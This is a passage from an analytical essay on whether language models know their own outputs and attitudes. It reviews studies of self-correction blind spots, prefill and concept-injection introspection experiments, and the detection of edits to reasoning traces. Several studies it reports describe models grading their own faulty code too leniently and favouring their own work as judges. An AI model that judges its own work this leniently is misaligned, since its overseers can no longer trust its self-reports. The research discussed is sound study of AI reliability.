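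In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee compared models' explanations of their errors with their accuracy in other sessions. She gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to say who wrote each answer, how confident they were and what clue they had used. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, which misled most of the models. Lee then told them the true ages, asked what had led to their choices and counted the explanations that contained a form of the word "stereotype".

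| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Lee concludes that a model's ability to diagnose its errors doesn't predict how well it judges, since DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, least accurate and most confident model. This result depends almost entirely on DeepSeek V4. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones generally mentioned stereotypes more often. The study also used only three texts, and counting one word doesn't show whether the model was blaming itself. DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which suggests some of its self-criticism may be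 a habit of style.

Its diagnosis could still be correct. With no background information about the texts, DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, as a model that treats formal writing as a sign of age would do. Each session started afresh, so the explanation could not help it in the next one. But even a correct diagnosis would not show that DeepSeek V4 knew its reasons in the first person, because anyone who read the clues it had written down and the correct ages could have reached the same conclusion.

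## The same error in the model's own turn and in the user's turn

DeepSeek V4's explanations don't show whether it treated its mistakes as its own. Researchers can test this more directly by keeping an error exactly the same and changing only whether it seems to come from the model or from someone else. This change often makes a large difference, and models usually review text worse when it seems to be their own. If they evaluated their own text as any outside reader would, the change should make no difference.

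### Two places for "The answer is 3"

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to separate errors a model leaves uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to see them from errors it has the knowledge to correct but doesn't. In one version of the test, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and a prefill puts "The answer is 3" into the assistant's turn, which the model then continues. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without comment when the error is in its own turn, but explains at some length that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message.

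Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On a set of very easy questions, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an accuracy of 90.6 per cent when the error was in the user's turn and 46.2 per cent when it was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49, so it corrected its own errors about half as often as the user's. The blind spot can be large even when a model corrects few errors. A model that corrected 4 per cent of the user's errors and 1 per cent of its own would have a blind spot of 0.75.

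The easy set has 286 questions, with errors such as an answer that is off by one. A second set has 1,313 school mathematics problems whose solutions contain a reasoning error inserted by GPT-4.1. The third has 448 solutions with errors that language models made unprompted. Across 14 open models that do not write a reasoning trace, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4 per cent. The blind spot averaged 62.8 per cent on logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks.

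Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made in their own answers and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 64.5 per cent blind spot, which is measured only on errors that a model can correct for a user. A model's natural mistakes include many that it would not recognise in either turn. Tsui treats 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as the minimum share of mistakes that the models knew enough to catch. Some of those catches may have come from a second attempt at the problem, which can succeed whichever turn contains the mistake.

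Tsui warns that the design varies the role and position of the error together, and limits the claims to conversational role rather than authorship. This affects how to interpret the 64.5 per cent figure. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a correction, and the model has a new turn in which to give it. When the same words appear in the model's own turn, nobody has asked for a check, and the model is most likely to stop after a finished answer. The benchmark therefore shows that these models rarely interrupt themselves, which is not quite the same as showing that they review themselves badly.

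### What "Wait" changes

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the assistant's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of the errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 per cent. With reasoning mode on, the same weights reached 89.4 per cent.

"Wait" makes a model likely to take a second look at its answer, because the word often comes before one in ordinary writing, but it gives the model no evidence that anything is wrong. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

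Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the ordinary datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76.0 per cent. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors, although more than 98 per cent of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test, so the problem is probably much smaller in today's leading systems.

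Whether an error is in the assistant's turn or the user's also affects the model's activations. Tsui averaged the difference between the activations at an error in the assistant's turn and at the same error in the user's turn. Subtracting this average from the activations of two small models made them correct more of the errors in their own turn. When the subtraction was too strong, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message. "Wait" barely moves the activations in the direction of this subtraction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

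In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in which a model cannot detect an error because generating the error amplifies it. But the models in Tsui's test had not generated the errors they missed. Petrova and Vejsiu also explain the effect of "Wait" with a value at which their own theorem rules out a blind spot.

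### Asking for a review in both cases

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. Unlike Tsui, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning and to name and correct anything that looked wrong. In some conditions they also repeated the false claim, character for character, outside the reasoning, either in a user's message, as the output of a calculator, or in a block labelled as memory. The table gives the results for 30 mathematics problems per model.

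| Where the false claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B names and rejects it | Qwen2.5-72B gives the right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B names and rejects it | Llama-3.3-70B gives the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also as a calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
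| Also in a memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Of 12 combinations of model and subject, 10 showed a clear gain from at least one of these outside sources. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, since the rate rose only from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3 per cent.

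Final answers changed much less, and in no consistent direction, because the models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check such a claim but have not learned to single out a line of their own reasoning and explicitly reject it. Training mostly rewards a model for responding to what others have said. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only problems on which the models had failed to correct the claim unprompted, so it exaggerates how common the failure is. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the error every time, whether it was in the model's own turn or the user's.

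Chen and colleagues also tested when a false claim would mislead models on problems they could otherwise solve. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in 83.3 per cent of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning and in at most 3.3 per cent when it came from outside. This result bears more directly on ownership than the failure to name errors does. The model builds on a sentence in its own reasoning as a premise, much as it would on a belief, but treats the same sentence from someone else as a claim to check. However, adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory block as true raised its adoption of outside claims from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

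### Grading one's own code

In the comparisons so far, researchers had inserted the error into the model's turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, instead had about ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge work the models had done themselves. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix a reported problem, and rated how likely it was to be correct. Automatic tests showed whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating in the same turn, in a later turn, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

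Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that the ratings sort the patches perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For patches that GPT-5 wrote and graded, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context, 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same turn. It mainly overrated its faulty patches.

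The loss depended on who had written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in its own turn. These figures come from a single set-up. Khullar and colleagues found some similar leniency in every model they tested, though not in every setting. It also appeared when models rated how risky an action was, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it.

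As with the student's answer of 12:05, authorship can only matter through the text and the rest of the context, so GPT-5 need not have remembered writing the patches. A model may find code in its own style especially plausible, or it may tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. These tendencies alone can't explain the leniency, because GPT-5 sorted the same patches almost perfectly in a fresh context. It seems to be lenient only when the text is familiar and appears in its own turn.

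*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) concerns models' preference for their own work in general. Eight models judged their own and each other's medical conversations. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, at every length from two to eight turns. Opus scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did, but still preferred its own answers more often as they improved, from 51.6 to 88.4 per cent of the time. A model that often picks its own answer may therefore just have given the better one, so a comparison with outside judges is needed to tell whether it is favouring itself.

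### Does a fresh session help?

If a model is lenient towards work in its own turn, the obvious remedy is to paste the work into a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had generated, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported, so a perfect review scores 100 per cent.

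A review in a fresh session given only the finished text scored 28.6 per cent. A review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in that same session scored 21.7 per cent, clearly below the fresh session's score. A new session that also received the original request scored 23.8 per cent.

Song first reported that fresh sessions beat all three alternatives, then withdrew most of that claim after finding that it depended on one of three runs. Song also excluded a run of same-session reviews because most of its text appeared in the script that had written the result files. Language confounds the remaining comparison, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English, while the automatic scoring compared both with error descriptions in Korean. The study gives some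 reason to prefer a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a first review is worse in the original session.

A model in a fresh session still has the same weights, and so many of the same habits. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reused the same material and added reviewers from other companies. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer rather than because it was a different model.

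Few tests have been run on the newest models. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6.1 Sol had worked for 8.2 hours on a program, checking its version against a reference program. Its context listed one open item, the colouring of code in different languages. When the session resumed, 52 of its next 55 checks concerned that item, and it passed no additional tests in that hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, against 6 for the resumed session, and began to pass more tests within half an hour. This was one resumed run on one task. On two other tasks the continuing session kept improving, and the fresh session's early lead was only about half a point. In the case where history did harm, it narrowed what the model chose to check, which is a different problem from judging its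 own work too kindly.

### Telling a model that it wrote the text

In the studies so far, the model had to infer from the conversation that a text was its own. Khullar and colleagues also told models who had written a patch, while leaving the patch in the user's message. Naming the model itself, another model or nobody usually changed a model's average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Where the patch appeared in the conversation had a much larger effect.

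*Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar test. Claude models rated transcripts, and the researchers varied whether the prompt said the transcript came from Claude. This changed the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts credited to Claude.

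But stated authorship matters in other tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models answered a question and then read an argument against their answer. Across seven models, they changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt described the argument as their own earlier output. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models given a false identity favoured whichever model they had been told they were. So a statement about authorship can make an argument more persuasive or lead a model to favour a name, even if it hardly changes how strictly the model grades code.

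### A mark inside the model

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for whatever marks a text as the model's own. They tested 25 open models, including some from late 2026, by placing each of 150 short, neutral texts in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and in a system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. In 13 models, the activations over the text in the assistant's turn differed from those in the other two positions, which resembled each other. Seven of these 13 could also answer correctly when asked who had written the message, and none of the other 12 could.

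Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 otherwise. Li and colleagues then edited the models' activations. When they replaced the part that marked a text as the model's own with the corresponding part from the user's version, the models stopped attributing the text to themselves. When they added the mark to a user's message, the models attributed the message to themselves more often. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

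The mark also guides what a model does. In a guessing game, the writer of one message says they have thought of a secret number. The model should wait for guesses if the message is in the assistant's turn and guess if it is in the user's turn. The models that understood the game did this without being asked who wrote the message, and editing the mark changed which part they played.

This recognition can be fragile. The standard format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The older Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture but lacks the mark, and Li and colleagues found no relation between the mark and scores on difficult science questions. They suspect that it forms when developers train models as agents, which must distinguish their own records from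 everything else in the context.

### Ownership, habit or bias

On Burge's account, people use the concept "I" to mark an attitude as their own. The mark that Li and colleagues found has a similar but more limited function. It separates the model's own text from everyone else's, and the model acts on the difference. Chen and colleagues' reverse experiment also found that a model relies on claims in its own reasoning in a way that it doesn't rely on other people's claims. Together, these results are good evidence that some models treat certain text as their own, in a thin, functional sense.

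However, the mark depends on whose turn the text is in, not on who wrote it. Li and colleagues' models had not written any of the texts they claimed, and text that a model did write loses the mark when someone pastes it into the user's message. Martin would be in the same position if he assumed he had written every note in his desk drawer, including Helen's. A defender could reply that the model makes the text its own by relying on it, as a person can come to hold an opinion that began as someone else's. The 83.3 per cent figure supports this reply. But a person normally adopts an opinion because something supports it, whereas Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false sum because of the turn it was in.

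A learned habit of conversation explains the blind spot better than anything like self-regard. It reflects the kind of examples in a model's training, shrinks after a few thousand examples of another kind, and nearly disappears when the same weights run in a different mode. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found looks more like a human bias. They compare it to people's tendency to put more into a failing plan because they started it, and to remember their choices as better than they were. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports another resemblance to people. When models were asked to predict their own behaviour rather than a generic AI agent's, their predictions became more flattering but no more accurate.

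People and models differ in what triggers the bias. In Trouche's study, participants judged their own arguments more strictly when they believed that someone else had made them. Telling a model that it wrote a patch hardly changes the grade it gives, but moving the patch into the model's own turn does. Perhaps having text in its own turn is what believing "I wrote this" amounts to for a language model. Even then, the effect could be both a habit and a bias, since training could have taught the models to go easy on text in their own turn. Either way, the models treat the text differently because of a turn label, and none of these experiments shows that they know anything about the text that a reader would not.

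### Why poor reviews would not refute Burge

These results, in which a reviewer who takes a text as its own often does worse, do not count against Burge, because he does not claim that people are the best judges of their own beliefs. Helen may see at once that Monday's shortfall ruins the case against Ruth, while Martin needs a week. Yet only Martin's own verdict is immediately a reason for him to change his mind, and this could be true even of someone who is slow, lenient and usually wrong.

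Knowing what one thinks is also different from noticing that it is wrong. A model that leaves "The answer is 3" uncorrected may or may not know that 3 is its answer. Tests for the blind spot measure only whether it notices that 3 is wrong. Someone can have the self-knowledge that Burge defends and still hold false beliefs about arithmetic.

This defence has a limit, because the fourth step of Burge's argument is that reviews make our reasoning more reasonable. If a system's reviews of its own work nearly always made matters worse, the argument would not apply to that system. But reasoning models recover from most of the errors in Tsui's easier sets, and Claude's first review in its original session was about as good as one in a fresh session.

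Better performance wouldn't show that a model meets Burge's conditions either. A model with no blind spot would correct its own loan calculation as well as someone else's, which is just what Peacocke and Coliva's objection leads us to expect. Models with a blind spot don't fit that description because they treat their own text differently, but so far this has only made them less critical of it. Evidence of first-person knowledge would have to show an advantage, such as a model correctly denying that it wrote certain words in its own turn when nothing in the text shows that they came from elsewhere.

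## A word the model did not choose: the prefill experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) came close to testing whether a model can disown words in its own turn when nothing in the text shows that they were inserted. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's answer, then altered the model's activations to see whether it would accept the word as its own. Anthropic first published the experiment in 2025.

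### Did you mean to say "bread"?

The model reads a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and has to reply at once with the word it thinks of. Lindsey instead prefills its reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually say it was an accident.

That answer is correct, but it isn't evidence of first-person knowledge. Bread has nothing to do with clocks, so anyone reading the conversation could guess that something had gone wrong. Lindsey therefore repeated the conversation word for word while adding a representation of "bread" to the model's activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. To obtain this representation, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The result is a concept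 vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what is specific to bread.

With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had meant to say "bread". It made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then found the reason bizarre and backed away from it. In a second example, the made-up reason was more plausible, and the model stood by it.

| Where Lindsey added a vector | Word the vector stood for | Result or purpose |
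|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | The model usually disowns the prefilled word |
| Over the sentence | The prefilled word | The model disowns it less often |
| Over the sentence | Another random word | Shows how much any interference changes the answer |
| Over the user's question, after the prefill | The prefilled word | No similar drop |

Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and tried the vector at five strengths and in many layers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence, in case the vector had overwritten what it had read. In Opus 4.1, the vector worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers.

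Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and gives their rates only in charts. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Each drop is the largest Lindsey found at any strength and layer, which probably exaggerates the effect, because the largest result from many small samples tends to be partly due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why the effect in Opus 4.1 appeared across a range of neighbouring layers. All nine models are now well behind the newest ones.

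### Two answers to the same text

Anyone with the transcript could have given GPT-4's explanation of how it arrived at 39 pizzas, but here the transcript alone isn't enough to explain the model's answers. The sentence, the word "bread" and the user's question are the same with and without the vector, so someone reading only the transcript would have to give the same answer both times. The model's answer changed, so it must have depended on the activations that came before the word.

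It is less clear what those activations represent. Lindsey describes two ways a model could tell that a word was not its own. It could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could consult what it had already computed before answering, which Lindsey calls its intention. Lindsey thinks Opus 4.1 did something like the second, perhaps with an attention mechanism that compares the word in the answer with the word the model had expected. There are many possibilities in between, since a model can draw on any stage of its earlier processing.

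The vector might also have changed how the model understood the sentence. Someone who reads about the clock while smelling a bakery can copy the sentence perfectly and still find "bread" a natural reply. If the vector had a similar effect, the model could have reconsidered the sentence under its influence and concluded that it would have said "bread". The model would still be using information that isn't in the transcript, but not a record of what it had intended.

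### Haggis and a false memory of the question

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", which would not look out of place to a reader.

The experiment covered eight kinds of topic, including foods, sports and chemical elements. The model reliably detected short prefills in five of them, giving "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When it had chosen its own topic, it correctly said that nobody had prefilled its answer, probably because it had nearly settled on a topic before it began to write. In 50 attempts at each question, it chose from a much narrower range of topics than the same model did before its training as an assistant.

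Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the keys and values that the model had stored over the user's question with those from the question "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The text stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the states from the haggis question made it wrongly report a prefill. This worked in all eight topics, although the best moment to make the swap varied.

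The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to assess it. So the model seems to look back at the question only when it has to give a verdict. They take this to mean that it compares its answer with an intention stored over the question. But the swap also changes what the model can recall of the question itself. If it now remembers the user asking about haggis, an answer about haggis looks normal and an answer about pizza looks wrong, as they would to any reader who misremembered the question. So the swap alone can't show whether the model is relying on a stored intention or a false memory of what the user said.

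The model's verdict before the swap is harder to explain this way, because "Haggis is" fits the real question well. Someone who had watched the model answer the question 50 times might also suspect a prefill, but the model did not need to see those answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found a related advantage on simple tasks, where models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour.

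Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Five models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading the other models' answers to the same questions. Putting a text in the assistant's turn also lowered Llama-3.1-70B's entropy, but who wrote the text had a separate effect. So models can respond to a text's real author, even though the internal mark described earlier depends only on whose turn the text is in.

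This reaction seems to depend partly on how surprising each token is to the model. But when Asvin G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the haggis swap that carried information about surprise, the verdict didn't change. Transferring the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. The model therefore has information about its own text that affects its predictions but not its verdict about prefills. This fits the distinction in Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) between information a system uses and information available to its self-assessment.

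### Simpler explanations

Most follow-up work concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it notices one. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that studied the question within months.

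Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the effect in large open models, but those models often detected only that something was odd and made up what it was, usually naming something common and concrete. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) suggests a less interesting explanation for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B: injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question.

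Neither explanation fits the prefill experiment well. Lindsey's control with another random word would have revealed a general shift towards accepting words, and the drop in apologies went beyond that control. Lederman and Mahowald's models couldn't tell what had been injected, but Opus 4.1's answer depended on whether the vector matched the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 may still have been unable to name the concept, since checking whether two things match doesn't require identifying either.

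Some of the results for injected thoughts are also more favourable. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, as Lindsey did in the prefill test. The model reported an injection only 0.3 per cent of the time. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts it had received became more informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to computations spread over many parts of a model, and finds that the ability to detect injections comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

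Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Lindsey's injection tests show access to something beyond the text. They argue that this isn't enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that judges whether a film review is positive also uses its activations, but nobody would say it is introspecting. For introspection in their sense, the model must also represent its own states as states, for example by representing that something has altered its usual processing.

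To see whether models do this, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injected thought, even though their instructions explained the difference between this and an injection. They seem to have detected something unusual, but not whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues did not run this test on prefills, but their point applies there too. A mechanism that compares the expected word with the actual one could produce Opus 4.1's answers without representing either word as something the model had meant.

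### Edits that models miss

Nobody adds vectors to a model's activations in ordinary use, so it also matters how well models recognise text they didn't write without that help. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's turns and asked it whether it had written all the earlier text there.

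Claude Opus 4.5 recognised inserted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on its position, and never disowned its own text. With the strongest prompting tested, it recognised 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. Its verdict often did not match what it did next. In 28 per cent of cases where Wang and colleagues inserted the beginning of its answer, it said the text was not its own but still went along with it. In another 12 per cent, it returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion.

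Much of this recognition relied on cues an outsider could also see. An unfamiliar style made models more likely to disown a text. In longer coding tasks, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to text written by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for disowning the text. Some models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in these coding tasks, including most of its own successful work.

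Open reasoning models are poor at noticing edits to their reasoning traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four such models and warned the models that their traces might have been altered. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had been altered, and often no better. This was true even on many tests where the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace or replaced all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. Without a warning, the models performed at chance.

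The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. They should have done better on their own if they had been comparing each step with what they had expected to write. Instead they seem to have looked for anything strange. When the edit was an irrelevant extra step and the models knew there was one, they found it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases. They found deleted or reworded steps in only a few per cent. Napa and colleagues suspect that the strongest commercial models would do better, but the providers don't allow this kind of editing.

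A model would probably find it harder to notice an edited step in an argument than the word "bread". A word unrelated to the sentence is very unlikely, so a check on likelihood would catch it easily. A reworded step in a long argument might be almost exactly what the model would have written, in which case its earlier activations would give little sign of the edit.

### Is an inner record enough?

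Whether Opus 4.1 meets the fourth condition depends on what counts as observed evidence. If that means only what anyone could gather from a model's words and behaviour, Opus 4.1 seems to meet the condition at least some of the time. The verdict changed while everything a reader could see stayed the same, which none of the earlier cases showed.

An empiricist could accept this result, because a mechanism that checks a word against earlier activations looks like a simple version of Armstrong's self-scanning process. Burge would reply that internal scanning is still observation. The earlier state and the later check are separate, so the check could go wrong however carefully the model judged. The experiment gives no evidence of the kind of awareness Boyle describes, which needs no such check.

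This is a demanding standard, because the user asks what the model meant a moment ago, and a person would have to answer from memory. Burge's protection from error covers only present attitudes, so a person could fail this test and still have the self-knowledge he defends. The experiment is better evidence about whether a model remembers its earlier states than about whether it knows its current ones.

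### A mistake, but whose?

In Lindsey's experiment, an injected vector made Opus 4.1 say that it had meant a word it hadn't chosen. This matters to Burge if it was a brute error, a mistake that involves no failure in the one who judges. If models can make such errors about their own attitudes, they know those attitudes only the way people know about physical objects such as apples and mirrors.

The model does seem to have judged as well as it could when it concluded that it had meant to say the word, because it consulted the best record it had and the record fitted. But in Begby's example the mirror is outside the observer, whose eyes are working well. Lindsey changed the model's processing, which is more like giving someone a drug that creates a false memory. Burge's entitlement depends on memory working properly, so he could call this a malfunction and deny that the model was entitled to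 its judgement. This seems the better description, because nothing in the model's circumstances misled it.

It is also possible that the model was partly right. If having an intention to say "bread" just consists in having activations of this kind, Lindsey gave the model that intention and the model reported it correctly. It was then wrong only about where the word came from. A man would make the same mistake if he decided to raise his arm, someone else lifted it before he moved, and he said that he had raised it. He would be right that he intended to raise his arm but wrong about what moved it.

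Errors of that kind can occur without a vector. If the prefilled word had been "time", the model might well have been about to say it anyway, and would reasonably but wrongly have claimed the word as its own. That would be a brute error about who produced the word, but not about what the model had in mind. A clear counterexample to Burge would be a model that is wrong about its present attitude while its processing and judgement are both sound, and none of these experiments tested for that.

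### Knowing what one meant without knowing why

Even if Opus 4.1 knew that it had meant to say "bread", it didn't know why. Lindsey had used a vector to put the concept of bread into its activations, but the model made up a connection between the word and the sentence, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects made up reasons for their choices. A person can know what they chose and still invent the explanation, and the condition of actual reasons concerns the explanation.

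People don't usually have reasons for word associations, so this experiment could hardly have shown that the model knew its reasons. Suppose a model wrongly says a train arrives at 12:05 and can tell from its earlier activations that it meant to say 12:05. This would help it rule out a prefill, but not identify the mistake that led to 12:05. A similar experiment could alter the activations that represent the journey's length, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model what length it had used. If its answer matched the altered activations, that would be evidence that it could report one of its reasons without reading it in the text.

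## Reasoning models that correct an error without saying so

Lindsey's model accounted for the word "bread" because a user asked about it. Models also correct errors in their own text without being asked, and they don't always mention it. This happens in reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before they reply, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. In these traces, models sometimes reconsider their work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that made such traces famous, would stop with a remark like "Wait... let's re-evaluate step-by-step" and try another method.

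A reasoning model can change its answer without saying so, and a remark like "wait" doesn't necessarily mean that it has changed its mind. Such a remark still looks like critical reasoning in Burge's sense, because the model seems to find fault with a step and change course.

### How often second thoughts change the answer

For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models working on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each point where a candidate answer appeared, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94 per cent of the marks. Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, then recorded whether the answer had changed.

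More than 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Between 17 and 48 per cent of a model's tokens came after its first candidate answer, but they raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Confirming a first answer doesn't show that a model is a bad reviewer, since a review of a right answer ought to confirm it. The share of wrong first answers that the models corrected would be more useful. If a model gets 80 per cent right at first and reflection adds 3 points, it has corrected, on balance, 3 of every 20 wrong answers. On Burge's account, a verdict can also be a reason to keep an attitude, so a proper review may end in confirmation. However, a reviewer that just approved its earlier beliefs,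 as Kornblith thinks people usually do, would produce much the same figures.

Reflection seems to help more during training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Perhaps the models learned several routes to the same answer from the longer traces, but they hardly learned to correct themselves.

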